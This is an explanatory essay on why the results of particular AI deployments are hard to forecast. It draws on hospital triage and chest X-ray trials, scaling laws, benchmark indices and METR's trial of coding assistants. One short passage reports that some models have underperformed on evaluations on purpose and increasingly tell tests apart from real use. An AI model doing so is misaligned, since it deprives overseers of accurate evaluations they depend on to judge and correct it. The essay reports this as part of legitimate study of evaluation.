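# Why the outcomes of particular AI deployments are hard to forecast

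## Trend forecasts and forecasts of single deployments

People who buy, build or regulate the artificial intelligence (AI) systems now used in hospitals, offices, cars and homes have to predict how those systems will turn out. A trend forecast is a prediction about an aggregate, such as the industry's total revenue or employment across a whole economy. A deployment is a particular AI system put to a particular use, with particular people, in a particular place. A deployment-level forecast is a prediction about what will happen in one deployment, or in one narrow kind of deployment.

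A forecaster can estimate the leading models' average score next year across a set of benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks, each with a scoring rule) by plotting past scores and extending the line. The forecaster also gets some help from scaling laws, the regular relations between the resources that go into training a model and its general performance. It is harder to forecast whether an AI triage tool that one hospital is about to install will shorten waits in its emergency department over the same year. The hospital has never used the tool, so it has no past results to extend, and the outcome will depend on its nurses, beds and patients as well as on the software.

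Triage is the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) describes a tool that three emergency departments in one American health system adopted between 2021 and 2023. A nurse enters the patient's vital signs and main complaint. The software estimates the risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of admission, then recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse can overrule it. Patients at the urgent levels go in first, those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area that needs no bed, and those at level 3 usually wait longer. The tool can therefore shorten waiting times only by changing how nurses sort patients, and only if the department has somewhere to quickly treat those whom nurses move to less urgent levels.

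The tool seems to have worked in these three departments. The share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292 even though the departments handled 9.6% more visits. After adjusting for other changes, Levin attributes about 16 of the 19 minutes to the tool. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group and Levin works for a diagnostics company. Healthcare Innovation's *Study* reports a similar gain at Mayo Clinic Arizona, where a decision tree that researchers had derived from a machine-learning model cut the total stay by 11 minutes, or 4.2%, in a 13-week trial with 11,015 patients.

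An average across past studies doesn't settle how well an AI triage model will perform at the next hospital. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) pooled four studies of how well such models identify adults who will deteriorate or need critical care. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who does deteriorate above one who does not. The average AUC was 0.874, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.845 to 0.898. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the AUC from a new setting should fall, was more than twice as wide, from 0.803 to 0.922. Both ranges are rough because they rest on only four studies. The AUC also measures only how accurately a model ranks patients. Ashour and El-Banna warn that a good AUC does not establish better outcomes for patients, and a forecast about waits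 depends on several further steps going right.

### Three ways to miss

A forecast can get the direction right and the size wrong. The LungIMPACT trial is an example, because its researchers had written down what they hoped to find. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which tested software that spots suspicious chest X-rays so that radiologists can read those first. It was a randomised trial, which assigns people or tasks by chance to use or not use a tool, so that the difference in results can be credited to the tool. Across five English hospital trusts, the software sent alerts on randomly chosen weekdays. On the other days it marked the images but did not reorder the queue.

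The team had sized the trial to detect a cut of 10 days in the time to a lung cancer diagnosis, which it considered a conservative target. Over 93,326 X-rays, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan, the more detailed follow-up, was 53 days both with and without the alerts. Diagnosis took 44 days with the alerts and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* had reported interim results from the same hospitals that showed a statistically significant gain in time to CT, 27 days with the alerts against 32 without, which the final results did not bear out.

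People also have to agree on what they are measuring before they can say that a forecast got the size of an effect wrong. Levin calculated that the triage tool raised the three departments' operating margin by $12.6 million if most of a hospital's costs stay fixed when more patients come, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. A forecast of $5 million would have been far too low under the first assumption and far too high under the second.

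A forecast can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Policymakers and evaluators interviewed for *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies* cited Scared Straight, a programme that took young people on prison visits to deter them from crime but had the opposite effect. They distinguished policies that backfired from those that did nothing. A policy that does nothing is the extreme case of a forecast getting the size of an effect wrong.

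Forecasters can also miss outcomes that they never thought to ask about. The same interviewees mentioned smoking bans, whose planners had considered only long-term health and were surprised by a quick fall in deaths from heart disease. In an unplanned analysis of the LungIMPACT trial, Woznitza and colleagues found 53 people with lung cancer whose X-rays the software had marked as abnormal and the radiologist had reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both the software and the radiologist identified an abnormality. If a forecaster predicts 10 days and the result is two, a tally of forecasting accuracy records an error of eight days, but it records no error for a question the forecaster never considered. The tally therefore leaves out what may be the most important failures.

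The smoking-ban case also shows that a surprise can be good. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made this point in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which distinguished what people fail to foresee from what they do not want. The drop in heart deaths was unforeseen but welcome. A hospital, on the other hand, may expect some false alarms from its software and still dislike them. An unanticipated outcome is therefore a result, good or bad, that the people who planned or forecast the deployment did not expect.

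Merton also listed the sources of such surprises. People act on incomplete knowledge, sometimes because the relevant facts are unavailable or would take too much time or effort to find. They make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. They can want the intended result so badly that they don't consider other consequences, or hold values that require the action regardless of its consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes and therefore turn out wrong.

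The forecast for LungIMPACT seems to have been based on an earlier study, in which members of the same team cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. In that study, radiographers read each X-ray at once and sent patients with suspicious images for a CT scan the same day, whereas the LungIMPACT software only moved images up a queue. Woznitza and colleagues reply that nobody could have predicted the null result with certainty, since the earlier study had succeeded under similar shortages of staff and scanners. That seems fair, and the forecast was reasonable even though it turned out to be wrong.

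### Why averages are easier

Suppose that 100 hospitals install triage tools and a forecaster expects waits to fall by 5% at each of them. Individual hospitals will differ from that, some by a lot. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecast error at one hospital, say 20 percentage points, and let r be the correlation between the errors at any two hospitals. With n hospitals, the variance of the average error is the sum of n variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rs², all divided by n². This simplifies to:

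variance of the average error = s² × [(1 − r)/n + r]

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance of the average error is 400/100 = 4. Its standard deviation is then 2 points, a tenth of the standard deviation at a single hospital. One hospital's bad luck with staffing offsets another's good luck, so the forecaster can predict the average without knowing about either.

If r is 0.3 instead, the variance becomes 400 × (0.007 + 0.3), or about 123, and the standard deviation is about 11 points. It would still be about 11 with a thousand hospitals, because the term (1 − r)/n shrinks as n grows but the separate r term does not. At this correlation, errors cancel across 100 hospitals only about as much as they would across three hospitals with uncorrelated errors.

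A hospital manager would ask whether waits will fall at all. If outcomes follow a bell curve around the expected 5% drop, the chance of a fall at any one hospital is about 60%. The chance that the average wait across all 100 hospitals falls is over 99% if the errors are independent, but only about 67% if they have a correlation of 0.3.

Averaging removes independent errors but leaves correlated errors, which tend to go the same way in many cases at once. AI has many sources of correlated error. Many hospitals may buy from the same vendor, so one faulty update reaches them all, and a new regulation applies to every hospital in the country on the same day. Errors in forecasting the benchmark average can be correlated too, because the same few models take all the tests, and an unexpected advance in training can raise most of the scores together. Trend forecasts can therefore fail badly even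 with a large sample, and a forecaster who treats 50 benchmarks as 50 separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

The forecast for a single hospital still contains both the shared error and that hospital's local error. With s at 20 points and r at 0.3, the shared part has a standard deviation of about 11 points and the local part about 17. The formula only compares an average with the cases that make it up, so it does not prove that every trend forecast is safer than every deployment-level forecast. Next month's waits at a familiar hospital may well be easier to predict than the AI industry's revenue in ten years. The formula also does not measure how accurate past forecasts have been.

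### Why single outcomes are harder

A deployment usually has to meet several conditions before it delivers what its planners promised. For the triage tool to shorten waits, the model must be accurate for this hospital's patients. Nurses must enter the right facts, and they must act on the recommendation. The department must have a fast track with room in it, and the beds and scanners that patients need next must keep up with demand. The rules must permit all of this. If each of these six conditions has a 90% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or only about 53%.

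In LungIMPACT, the alerts sped up X-ray reports, but the later steps did not get faster. The alerts saved about 13 hours of a wait of roughly 45 days, or around 1%, so the faster report could matter only if it also sped up the later steps. Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Of the 2,766 scans that took place within two weeks, only 477 met that limit, and those were split almost evenly between days with alerts and days without.

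The 53% figure assumes that the six conditions are independent. If they tend to hold or fail together, the chance of success is higher, up to 90%. This happens to some degree when one cause affects many of the conditions. For example, a well-run department with a committed head nurse probably enters good data, uses the tool and keeps its fast track open. If no two conditions ever fail together, their six 10% chances of failure add up to 60%, and the chance of success drops to 40%.

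Conditions can pull against each other in practice. A model that misses fewer cancers may raise more false alarms, and staff who see too many false alarms may stop paying attention, a danger that Woznitza and colleagues discuss. In their trial the software and the radiologist's report disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Specialists reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that called for action in 21,511. (The radiologists said that they could dismiss most of the false alarms quickly, so the harm may have been small.)

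A good objection to multiplying probabilities is that anyone can make a project look hopeless by dividing its conditions more finely. Twelve conditions at 90% each give a 28% chance of success. In their 1973 book *Implementation*, the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, had needed. Even at 99% each, the chance of getting all 70 is just under half. By that arithmetic, hardly any federal programme should succeed, yet some do. Alexander (2008), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined this paradox and Bowen's attempt to resolve it by dropping the assumption that the agreements are independent.

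A forecaster can estimate a deployment's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions it depends on, each given that the earlier ones have held. If the first of six conditions has a 90% chance and each of the other five has a 98% chance, the total is 81%. People can also try again when a condition fails. A hospital whose nurses ignore the tool can retrain them, and one with a full fast track can open another room. If each condition has a 90% chance on the first attempt and an independent 90% chance on a second, it has a 99% chance of being met, and all six together have about a 94% chance. But second attempts take time, so a forecast of next year's waits can include only the fixes that the hospital finishes by then.

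## What a general capability score says about one task

The triage tool could shorten waits only if its model was accurate for that hospital's own patients. Buyers often have to judge such a condition before they have tried the system. For the language models behind chatbots, they tend to start from a general capability measure, a number that sums up a model's ability across many tasks. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to summarise referral letters for its doctors. It may be able to find out how much computing power was used to train the model, its training loss (a measure of how well it predicts text), and its scores on dozens of benchmarks. None of these numbers came from referral letters. Someone has to infer training loss from computing power, benchmark scores from training loss, and performance on the hospital's letters from benchmark scores, and each step loses some information about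 that performance.

### From computing power to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 2.30 if p was 0.1, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Researchers average this over a large sample of text to get the model's overall loss.

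A scaling law relates the average loss to the computing power, the amount of text and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that go into training. In its simplest form, for any one of these resources:

loss = (X/k)^(−a)

X is the amount of the resource, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from small models. The relationship is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and researchers can extend that line to a model that nobody has built yet. If a is 0.05, every tenfold increase in X cuts the loss by about 11%. The line holds only while the other resources increase along with X. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the three resources to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the result. The paper reports that real models had stayed remarkably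 close to such lines across several orders of magnitude. That made it much easier for companies to justify expensive training runs, because they could estimate the gain before paying for it.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, though, and any one ability accounts for very little of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to the answer to a sum. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1, the probability it gives the right token rises from about 5% to 90%, so it has more or less learned to add. This lowers its average loss by only 0.0003, which is too little to notice on the chart.

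### Sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, built their thesis on this contrast. Developers can predict the loss of a large generative model, they argued, but nobody can predict its specific abilities, the inputs that people will give it, or its outputs. They listed four features of such models:

- General performance improves smoothly as developers add resources in the right proportions.
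- Performance on a specific task can jump abruptly.
- People can type in anything, so a model may have whole areas of skill that nobody discovers until someone happens to ask.
- The model can reply with anything, so its outputs are hard to predict even for a fixed task.

A model's performance on a specific task can jump as the model gets larger, as happened with three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, got fewer than 1% of sums right if they had under 6 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80% right. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar pattern on a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

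Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to predicting the weather, where single days are harder to predict than seasonal averages. A model's average performance can likewise change smoothly while individual abilities jump. They say it is unclear which abilities will jump or when.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" illustrates open-ended inputs with AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on an adapted GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The researchers also tested how well language models could predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida. They oppose this use, and the models' developers had not trained them for it. Larger models came closer to the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, but they also increasingly made its racial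 error, wrongly predicting reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. A developer looking only at the loss curve would have had no reason to expect either result.

For the hospital with the referral letters, open-ended inputs and outputs are a bigger problem than sudden jumps, which matter mostly to people forecasting models that don't exist yet. The hospital can test a finished model on a few hundred old letters, but not on the letters doctors will send next year or the questions its staff will think to ask once they have the chatbot.

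### How the scoring rule makes a jump

To describe the jumps, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

The scoring rule arguably creates much of the suddenness. A test of addition usually gives credit only if every digit is right. If the answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is pⁿ. The same arithmetic gave the triage tool only about an even chance of meeting all six of its conditions, even though each was fairly likely to hold. The table shows how the chance of a fully correct answer changes as p steadily improves.

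| Chance that each token is right | Chance that a 4-token answer is fully right | Chance that a 50-token answer is fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | about 0% |
| 80% | 41% | about 0% |
| 90% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 81% | 8% |
| 99% | 96% | 61% |

The GPT-3 results look much less strange when converted to the share of digits each model got right. If each sum had a four-digit answer, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right, a fairly steady climb for models of 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. These figures are rough because the digits aren't really independent. A small test also makes the improvement look more sudden than it is, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will probably score zero on a test of 100 sums.

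This helps a forecaster who can measure the small models digit by digit, but it is much less useful to someone who needs the answer. An accounts clerk can't use a total with three correct digits out of four, so for the clerk the jump from 8% to 80% is real. Long answers also magnify small forecasting errors. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per token and the model achieves 90%, the success rate on a 50-token answer that has to be entirely right is 0.5% instead of the expected 8%.

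A more lenient scoring rule does not remove every sudden jump in performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, acknowledge that a different measure sometimes smooths the curve, but cite later work in which some abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent" anyway.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, to see how well loss predicts scores on individual tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The 39% counts only the tasks whose scores a simple formula could extrapolate. Bigger models do better on a larger share, because scores in the last group also improved eventually.

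A seemingly harmless choice of measurement can also reverse a result. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers measure their loss on a shared sample that none of them trained on. Lourie and colleagues looked at two such collections, C4 and RedPajama, and at a test of answering questions in conversation. The models and their test answers stayed the same, but RedPajama seemed to produce the better models for a given loss when the shared sample was web text, and C4 did when it was computer code.

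Loss is a better guide when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same text to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. This helps a developer who can train two designs on the same text before choosing one. The hospital, however, is comparing products from companies that trained on different text and don't disclose most of it. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows that models with equal computing budgets but different training text get different scores on the same benchmarks, and criticises average loss for counting every token as equally important. Companies also do a lot of work on a model after its main training run, such as training it to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this work can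 change the model's scores substantially, even when the computing power used for the main run stays the same.

Some of the unpredictability that Ganguli and colleagues described came from weak forecasting methods, which have since improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the same contrast between smooth averages and scores on single tasks, which can rise, level off or fall. It describes a neural network that predicts a model's score from the model's losses on individual tokens, whereas older formulas use only the average loss. Across 66 tasks, the network beat the usual formula by 44% on average.

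van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to deal with small models that score near zero and so give a forecaster nothing to extend. They made each benchmark easier by degrees, for example by showing the model the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first two tenths, and so on. Even weak models score something with enough help. The team then fitted one curve to model size and amount of help together, and read off what a large model should score with no help at all. On a benchmark of school maths problems, they used models with at most a thousandth of the target's computing power and came within 3 percentage points of its actual score of 25.9%. A standard scaling law missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

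That is an impressive gain, and it is evidence against the claim that single benchmark scores can't be forecast. But the method needs either a correct solution to every problem or a stronger model that can already do the task. Nobody has a worked solution for shortening emergency department waits that they could reveal a tenth at a time. The method also predicts only a benchmark score.

### One number for many benchmarks

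Buyers rarely see a model's loss, but they do see benchmark scores, often too many to take in. No model has taken every test, and most tests are useful only for a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine them into one scale. Their method is behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI keeps up to date. They suppose that each model m has a single capability C and each benchmark b a single difficulty D, and that:

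score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If α_b is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one half a unit below it 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α whose predicted scores come closest to the known ones. The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The overlaps were enough to put models that had never taken the same test on one scale.

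A single capability score explains much of the variation between models on individual benchmarks, averaging 81% for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25. It also explained 85% of the variation in a measure that wasn't used to fit it, the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long people take to do them. The median for single benchmarks was 62%, and the few that did better than the capability score covered very few models. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and a trend line drawn in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's capability. The line didn't account for the rapid spread of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

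The errors are still big enough to matter to a buyer. If a statistical model explains 81% of the variation in scores, its typical error is the square root of the remaining 19%, or about 44% of the scores' standard deviation. On a benchmark where that standard deviation is 20 points, the typical error is about 9 points. The statistical model was fitted to those scores, so its errors would probably be larger on a new benchmark.

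Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, and some of their prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability number predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. The team takes this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. It cites another analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and maths.

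OpenAI's o3-high and xAI's Grok 4 both have a capability of 2.51 in the list. The equation contains nothing else about a model, so it gives the two practically the same expected score on every benchmark. But models with the same overall capability can have different strengths. If model A has a capability of 3.0 at coding and 2.0 at reading images, and model B has the reverse, an index that weighs the two skills equally puts both at 2.5. On two benchmarks of difficulty 2.5 with a slope of 2, one for each skill, the index predicts that both models will score 50%. In fact, A would score 73% on coding and 27% on images, and B the reverse. If many of the hospital's referral letters arrive as scans of handwriting, B is clearly the better choice, but the index rates the two models equally. Gaps this wide are presumably uncommon, because otherwise one number would not fit the data as well as it does.

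The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues think theirs lean towards maths and reasoning and often lack realism. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would make it count double, even with no change in the models. The index leaves out speed and price, which can determine whether a deployment makes sense.

### From benchmarks to use

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in use. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this gap as a central problem in judging what AI can do and gives several reasons for it. Some models have trained on the test questions, and most developers don't track or disclose this. Multiple-choice questions let a model find the right answer by shortcuts. Tests also leave out the irrelevant details, odd phrasing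 and interruptions that people introduce at work. In one study they cite, adding irrelevant information to maths problems significantly reduced accuracy.

The average may also cover people unlike those who will use the system. In another of their examples, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. An average of the two, about 46%, would be far from the accuracy for either country. Researchers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The triage models showed a milder form of it, since their accuracy varied more between settings than the pooled average suggested.

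Bengio and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from language models that researchers trained to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A buyer comparing those scores would not have seen the difference in reliability. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well a person and the model would do together. Medical researchers have found the same gap between benchmark results and results with users.

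Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. In experiments, some models have done worse in an evaluation than they could elsewhere, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Subtracting ten points from every benchmark score would therefore not fix the problem. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so some of their examples, such as a pop-up advert that disrupts an AI agent, may be out of date. Their reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance are less dated, because they mostly concern the tests and the users rather than the models.

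Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected more than two dozen cases of systems that did well in evaluation but disappointed in use. They identify three kinds of cause. Evaluators measure something convenient instead of what people need, they measure it once and ignore what happens later, or they report an average that hides failures for particular groups. One case is a model from the health-software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients. Because Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for failures, their collection can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, but it does show that they occur in fields as different as law, teaching and medicine.

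Even in software, where a computer can check much of the work, a benchmark score can miss part of what a real task requires. A coding benchmark typically gives the model a programming task and runs automatic tests on the result, but the people who maintain a real project want more than that before they accept a change. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which an agent wrote code that worked but still needed significant human effort before a real project could use it. The code had problems with documentation, formatting and general quality, which the automatic tests didn't cover.

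To forecast how much usable code an agent will produce, a team therefore needs two numbers:

share of changes accepted = share that pass the tests × share of passing changes that maintainers accept

If 80% of an agent's changes pass and maintainers would accept half of those, the team can use 40% of its output. A new model that passes 90% of the time raises this to 45% if maintainers still accept half of what passes, or to about 68% if its code is cleaner and they accept three quarters. A benchmark that reports only the pass rate gives 90% in both cases. The share that maintainers accept also varies between projects, since some have strict style rules and others accept any code that runs.

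Maintainers can also miss flaws in the changes they accept. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research that found security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of the programs generated by GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those tests are several years old, so the figure is a poor estimate for current models. Still, a program can pass every functional test and contain a vulnerability that only an attacker would look for, and a team might not discover it until long after counting the change as a success.

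## Coding assistants that slowed experienced developers

A team that knows how much of an AI tool's code it can use still doesn't know how much time the tool will save. Developers have to write prompts, then read and fix the output, which can take longer than writing the code themselves. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure the difference in time, and asked the developers and outside experts to predict the result.

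For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The typical project was about ten years old, contained over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

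Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. On 136 tasks they could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and on the other 110 they had to work without generative AI. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The tasks took two hours on average. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent revising the code after another developer reviewed it.

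The team fixed the list of tasks before the coin flips because some earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pull requests (sets of changes that a developer submits for review). Both counts can rise without anyone getting more done, for example if AI writes wordier code or developers split one piece of work into three. To estimate the effect on time, the team fitted this equation:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(time the developer expected to need without AI)

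AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The last term adjusts for how hard the task was, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. The adjustment matters because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. Developers estimated that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Average times were 34% longer with AI, but the equation gives an increase of 19% after adjusting for difficulty.

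### What everyone expected

Nearly everyone had expected AI to save time.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

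The experts knew a good deal about the setting. METR gave them a description of the trial and of Cursor, explained how it had chosen the developers, and included a table with the size, age and popularity of each project. It also paid them for accuracy. Most could earn up to $50, and about a third up to $100, under this rule:

payment = max(0, $50 × (1 − (true ratio − guessed ratio)²))

The experts guessed the ratio of the average time without AI to the average time with it, which turned out to be about 0.84. An expert who expected a 38% saving would have guessed 1.61 and earned about $20. The incentive was modest, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that because payments couldn't fall below zero, experts didn't always do best by giving their honest estimate. Still, the experts had studied the setting and stood to gain from an accurate guess.

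Averaging 88 forecasts did not help, because almost all of them were wrong in the same direction. Even the most pessimistic machine learning experts expected no change, though at least one economist expected AI to increase completion time by 82%. Correlated errors like these also kept the average across 100 hospitals from becoming reliable.

The developers were fairly good at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They also had some sense of where AI would help, as it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings, a third or more. But they consistently overestimated the benefit.

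Using the tools for many hours barely changed the developers' minds. One likely reason is that each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. If a task took two hours with AI, the developer never found out that it would have taken an hour and 40 minutes by hand.

### Why the tools cost time

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other nine. They call this analysis speculative because 246 tasks are too few to test so many explanations separately.

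One of the five factors was that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify the AI's code, and 56% said they often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. But they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it, in addition to the time they spent writing prompts.

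The size and complexity of the projects made this worse. Developers reported that the AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code, and they then had to find and undo those edits. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. People on the project knew this from working with its data, but the model had never seen the data, and explaining it in a prompt would have been very hard.

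AI also had less to add because the developers already knew their projects well. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as more expert. The tools could be very useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) for the first time, estimated that AI had saved three hours.

These four factors explain why AI helped so little, but they don't fully explain a slowdown. Developers who noticed that AI was slowing them down were free to stop using it, which would have brought the effect close to zero. The fifth factor, over-optimism, explains why developers kept using AI: they believed it was saving them time.

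The developers may also have liked AI for reasons other than speed. Some said that working with it took less effort, though reports about this were mixed, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. A developer might sensibly accept slower work if it was easier, but that preference would not explain why the developers thought they had been faster.

### What a forecaster could have known

The experts' briefing contained much of the information they needed to anticipate three of the five factors. It described the developers as experienced contributors, and its table showed that many of the projects were large and old. A forecaster could have inferred that people who had worked on such projects for years would have a lot of knowledge that a model lacked.

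The AI's reliability was harder to judge from a briefing, but METR could have measured it in a short pilot by giving the tool to a few developers for a week and counting how many suggestions they kept. Over-optimism was the hardest factor to anticipate, because a forecaster who shares it has no reason to look for it, and asking the developers would only have reinforced the error. A careful forecaster who recognised the other four factors, and assumed that developers would drop a tool that slowed them, would probably have predicted a small saving or none. That forecast would have been much closer to the result than 38%, but it would still have missed the slowdown.

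Earlier research gave the experts good reason to expect a speedup. In a 2023 trial by Peng and colleagues, developers who used GitHub's Copilot finished a task 56% faster. Paradis and colleagues found a 21% gain in speed in a 2024 trial inside a company. The two expert groups' average forecasts were almost exactly midway between these figures, although there is no evidence that the experts arrived at them that way. Such trials were a natural reference class, a set of similar past cases used as the starting point for a forecast.

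However, the cases were less similar than they looked. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic JavaScript web server that passed automatic tests. The developers started from scratch, so they needed no knowledge of an existing project, and they did not have to satisfy a reviewer. The models' training data also probably included many such servers. METR's developers had to produce code that their projects would accept, which requires more than passing tests.

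Earlier work also suggested that experience would matter. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises field experiments by Cui and colleagues in which AI raised developers' output by 26% on average, with larger gains for those newer to their jobs. Studies of customer support and professional writing had found a similar pattern. A forecaster could have used these results to predict a smaller gain for METR's experienced developers, though none of them pointed to a slowdown.

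### Objections to the trial

The sample was small, at sixteen developers, and the confidence interval, which METR (2026) gives as 2% to 39% more time, only just excludes zero. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the slowdown did not come from one or two people, and several other methods of analysis gave similar results. On the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the screen recordings and 24% when measured by reported times.

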